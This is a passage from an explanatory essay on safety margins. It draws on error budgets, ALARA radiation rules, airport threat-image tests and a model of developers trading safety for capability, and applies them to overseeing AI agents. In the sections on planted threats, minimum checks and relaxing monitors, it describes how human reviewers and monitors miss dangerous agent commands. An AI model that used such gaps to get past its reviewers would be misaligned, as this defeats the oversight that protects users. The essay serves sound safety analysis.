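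An AI company could similarly switch off a bug-finding tool for a day on low-stakes projects to see whether its staff still find the bugs themselves. It should not switch off a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, because a single request that got through might do lasting damage.

### Which AI failures can have a budget?

A budget works best for failures that are common enough to count and easy enough to fix. If a customer-service agent sometimes sends people the wrong form, the company can decide how many wrong forms it will tolerate and let the agent take on harder questions as long as its errors stay below that number. Wrong forms cause problems for customers too, so customers should have some say in the number.

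Google treats some failures as more serious than others. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the problem while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to somebody else, Google would consider it appropriate to shut down the whole service. With a single error budget for both faults, a month without picture failures could offset a leak, much as very safe answers can offset unsafe ones when a language model is trained under a limit on the average. Setting a separate limit for each kind of fault prevents this, as setting a limit for each case does in training.

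Irreversible harm should have no such budget. A freeze after a bad month gives a website time to recover its record, but it cannot undo a death. The company also could not tell how much of the budget it had used. Suppose it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the real chance is 1 in 20. The year would still have a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophe, and the budget would then look untouched. A team that took this as permission to move faster would be adding to a risk already 500 times what the company had accepted.

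### Reducing harm below the limit

Radiation protection in the United States has worked on the opposite principle for about 50 years. The legal limit for a nuclear worker is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, but doses must also be kept "as low as is reasonably achievable", a rule engineers call ALARA. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines ALARA as "making every reasonable effort" to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical.

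The rule is based on a model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. Under this model, every reduction prevents some harm, even far below the limit, so the plant has to weigh that benefit against the cost. Suppose a plant values each rem avoided at $5,000. A $20,000 shield that spares ten workers half a rem each prevents $25,000 worth of harm, so the plant should install it even if all ten are well within the limit. A second $20,000 shield that saves only 1 rem in total is not worth buying.

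For the warehouse robot, this would mean penalizing every bump, including those within its harm allowance. The robot could still drive faster if it had better padding, as it did under a fixed penalty, but it would no longer let harm rise to the limit just because the allowance permitted it.

Actual doses are far below the limit. *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) reports an average of 0.16 rem among workers with a measurable dose, about 3% of the legal limit. ALARA is not the only reason, because plants would have a reason to keep doses down without it. Work in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive, since plants have to restrict access and carry out more surveys.

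That explanation may soon be tested. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to abolish ALARA while keeping the main dose limits. It argued that the rule had no reasonable stopping point in practice, and that plant operators felt they had to use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit. It also argued that what counted as reasonable depended too much on who was judging. The commission expects its whole package of changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

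It would replace ALARA with a graded approach, in which plants must add protective measures as doses pass fixed thresholds below the limit. Nieh, the commission's chairman, defends this in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* as clearer for the engineers who design reactors. The commission also considered relying mainly on fixed limits but decided the science did not support this, because nobody has established a dose below which the risk of cancer disappears.

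The dispute over ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", is partly about whether people use up slack. In McDermott's *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (2026), Doug True of the industry's trade association says that plants will not "let everything run up to the limits". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the commission should improve it. Kathryn Higley, who heads a national advisory council on radiation, sees problems on both sides. Under ALARA, a worker might wear a full suit and respirator against a small dose and suffer more from the heat than they would have from the radiation. But the commission once declined to adopt a stricter international limit, an average of 2 rem a year, partly because real doses were already lower. If it now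 drops the rule that helped to keep them low, that reason for the looser limit weakens.

The commission must respond to significant comments before it issues a final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. If the commission adopts the rule, doses in the following years will be some of the best evidence on whether organisations use up a margin they are no longer required to keep. The average dose could stay near 0.16 rem, as the industry expects. If doses instead clustered just below the new thresholds, plants would be treating each threshold as a limit.

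An AI company could apply the same principle to harms it can count, such as files an agent deletes by mistake. Even after meeting its own target, it would keep reducing them as long as each further reduction was worth the expense. For catastrophic risks, the company has no equivalent of a dosimeter, so it could not say how much harm a further precaution would prevent. Unless someone outside the company had a say, "reasonable" would then mean whatever the company was willing to spend.

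### Planting threats for reviewers to find

Airports use software to keep screeners alert for dangers that almost never appear. It inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require these tests, and in the United States screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

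The fake images make threats seem more common, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. They also give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out. However, airports have mainly used the method to train and assess staff, and its wide use does not show that it helps them find real bombs. The probe-trials research used four experiments to test whether it does, and whether any benefit extends to targets that look different from the planted ones. The second question is important for AI because the next dangerous action may not resemble any earlier one.

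Anthropic's study of Claude Code has already shown that planting fake dangerous commands can measure how often reviewers miss them. The testers saw a dangerous command that could not run, and most approved it. A company could plant such commands regularly and tell reviewers at once when they miss one. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 commands a week, one of which is harmful. Adding 19 harmless fakes would raise the share of commands that appear dangerous from 0.1% to about 2%, and would give the reviewer 19 more prompts to check.

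Planted threats also show how much evidence of safety a clean record provides. If reviewers catch only 25 of 50 harmful answers planted among a model's answers, then 1,000 answers with no reported harm are about as informative as 500 with perfect reviewing. Planting threats is therefore a good remedy for a margin that is only apparent. It works badly if the fakes are easy to recognise, because reviewers will learn to spot fakes instead of threats. Reviewers may also start to assume that anything alarming is a test, so they need to treat every threat as real until the system identifies it as planted.

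### Checks that a clean record cannot reduce

Under Google's error budgets, a team with a good record can release more changes, but the company's monitoring system keeps measuring the service. An operator can apply the same idea to an AI agent by setting a minimum amount of checking that stays in place however often the agent succeeds.

Suppose a bookkeeper no longer checks every receipt her agent enters, because it made no mistakes in the first 1,000. It now enters 1,000 a week, and after an update it starts getting 2% of them wrong. If she still checks 50 receipts a week at random, she has a 64% chance of catching an error in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If the agent's clean record has led her to check only 10 a week, the chance within four weeks is 55%. At 50 cents a check, the larger sample costs her $20 more a week.

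A minimum of this kind guards against an apparent margin, particularly when a system changes without anyone noticing. It is much less useful against a failure that does great harm the first time, since a random sample will probably miss it. It can also become a routine in which someone opens the required 50 receipts without reading them, so it works better alongside planted errors. People may also treat the minimum as enough, even when they have reason to look harder.

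Nobody seems to have compared AI operators who have a fixed minimum with those who do not. The case for a fixed minimum rests mainly on research on complacency and the arithmetic of sampling.

### Relaxing in small steps

Google tries a new version of a program on a small part of the workload before giving it to everyone, and it can withdraw a release that goes wrong. An AI company can relax its precautions in the same way. It might let agents work for 20 minutes without approval instead of 10 for a few customers, and decide beforehand what result would make it restore the 10-minute limit. OpenAI could ease Astra's safeguards this way, one monitor at a time.

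Small steps limit the damage if the margin turns out to be smaller than it looked, but their effects are hard to measure. If an agent causes harm once in 1,000 uses and a small relaxation raises that rate by a fifth, the company would need about 200,000 uses before the change and as many after it to have an even chance of detecting the difference. A company that takes the next step after a week with nothing unusual has learned very little about the effect of the last one.

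The steps also add up. Five increases of 20% make the risk about two and a half times as high, although each looks minor compared with the level before it. NASA's engineers similarly accepted more and more seal damage. The company should therefore compare every step with the original level of risk and keep a record of each step it had to reverse, like the lasting records that Bhatia and Neuman propose for errors that have been undone.

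Going back may also be harder than it looks. Customers who have reorganised their work around an agent that runs overnight will rely on it, as Google's engineers came to rely on Chubby, and will object to losing it. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions, but some steps cannot be reversed at all, such as releasing a model that thousands of people have since downloaded.

### Who decides when to relax?

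People who gain from relaxing a safeguard are badly placed to judge whether doing so is safe. Google's system depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches, and in Thurgood's policy the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the budget. At an AI company, the testers or an outside auditor could have the same power over a product team that wants fewer checks.

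A separate decision-maker can protect any kind of margin, but it slows decisions and often knows less about the system than the people who built it. It may also be too cautious, since people will blame it for an accident but rarely for a useful product that came out late. Critics of ALARA say nuclear regulation became too cautious in a similar way.

A separate decision-maker is not necessarily independent, either. The chief technology officer also wants successful launches. A regulator outside the industry can come under pressure too. The nuclear commission drew up its proposal after an executive order required it to reconsider ALARA as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity, though the proposal may still be right on its merits. Google describes its arrangement as a success but does not compare it with teams that decide for themselves, so the case for separating the decision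 rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

### Pairing safety work with a cap

The measures above mostly restrain people who run or check a system. Trammell's advice is about how developers decide how capable a system to release. His simplest suggestion is a policy that both improves safety and caps capability.

In the earlier example from his model, the developer responded to a doubling of safety work by tripling capability, and the chance of survival fell from 61% to 47%. If a rule had kept capability at its original level of 1, the chance of survival would have risen to 78%. The developer would still have gained from the safety work and the cap together in this example, since its expected value would have risen from 1.21 to 1.56, although it could have reached 1.89 without the cap.

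A cap on capability stops a developer from using a real safety gain to build a more dangerous system. But it also delays any benefits of the stronger system, and it is hard to specify because capability has no agreed unit. A cap on one company lets its rivals move ahead, and a company that sets its own cap can change it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for AI research.

Trammell also suggests favouring safety work that helps systems already due for release more than it helps far more capable ones. Suppose an improvement raises survival from 61% to 78% at a capability of 1 but does nothing above that. The developer then has no reason to go further, because a stronger system still adds as much danger as before, so survival stays at 78% without any cap. Better protection against data leaks in a bookkeeping agent might be such an improvement, while a general method for controlling very powerful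 agents would not.

Trammell notes, however, that other considerations can favour work on the most capable systems, especially if few people are doing it, and that society will need ways to control those systems if somebody builds them anyway. A developer that has only narrow safeguards will have nothing to protect the next model. His advice is a good reason to choose the narrower of two equally useful projects, but not to neglect work on the most capable systems.

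He also prefers areas where developers take a long time to respond, because the safety gain lasts until they do. He suggests giving developers who underestimate the danger better evidence, for example from tests of their models. This reduces risk by making them more careful, so there is no safety gain for them to use up.

### Should anyone hide a margin?

Trammell's most contentious suggestion is to prefer safety work whose effectiveness people underestimate. In the same example, suppose safety work doubles from 2 to 4 but the developer thinks it has risen only to 3. The developer will then choose a capability of 2, and survival will stay at 61% instead of falling to 47%, as it would if the developer knew the true value. The mistake lowers the developer's expected value only slightly, from 1.89 to 1.82. If the developer noticed no improvement, survival would rise to 78%.

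He mentions secret safety work as the extreme case but doubts it is practical, since a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it. He does not recommend lying to anybody. Still, a safety team following this logic could be tempted to understate its results, or a regulator to publish a stricter limit than it believes necessary.

Chubby suggests that this would not work for long where people can see how a system performs, since Chubby's users relied on its record and not on its published target. Drivers who discover that the police ignore the first 10 miles an hour over the limit will soon drive 10 over, and may do the same on a road where the limit has no safety margin. People who learn that one warning was exaggerated have reason to discount the next, even if it is accurate.

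Hidden margins also lead to bad plans. A hospital might reject a tool that would have saved lives, and researchers might spend years on a problem that somebody had already solved. Google warns of the same mistake on a smaller scale, when potential users avoid a service because they underestimate its reliability. The people who check a system need the true figure most. An inspector who does not know that a boiler's limit already includes an allowance may add a second one or let the owners remove the first.

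These are strong objections to deception, but they don't rule out discretion. Google advises teams to set a stricter internal target than the one they promise customers, so that they have time to fix problems before customers notice. The staff know about this margin and its purpose. An AI company could likewise give regulators its best estimate of a risk along with the uncertainty, and base its decisions on the worse end of the range. It could also favour safeguards that users rarely notice, such as a backup that runs in the background, without denying that they exist.

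One reader of Trammell's post proposed an honest version of the same idea, which is to publicise how little a safety measure has achieved when people overrate it. This corrects their estimate of the margin, so they can plan better. It fails if a developer has already based its plans on the higher estimate and will not change them.
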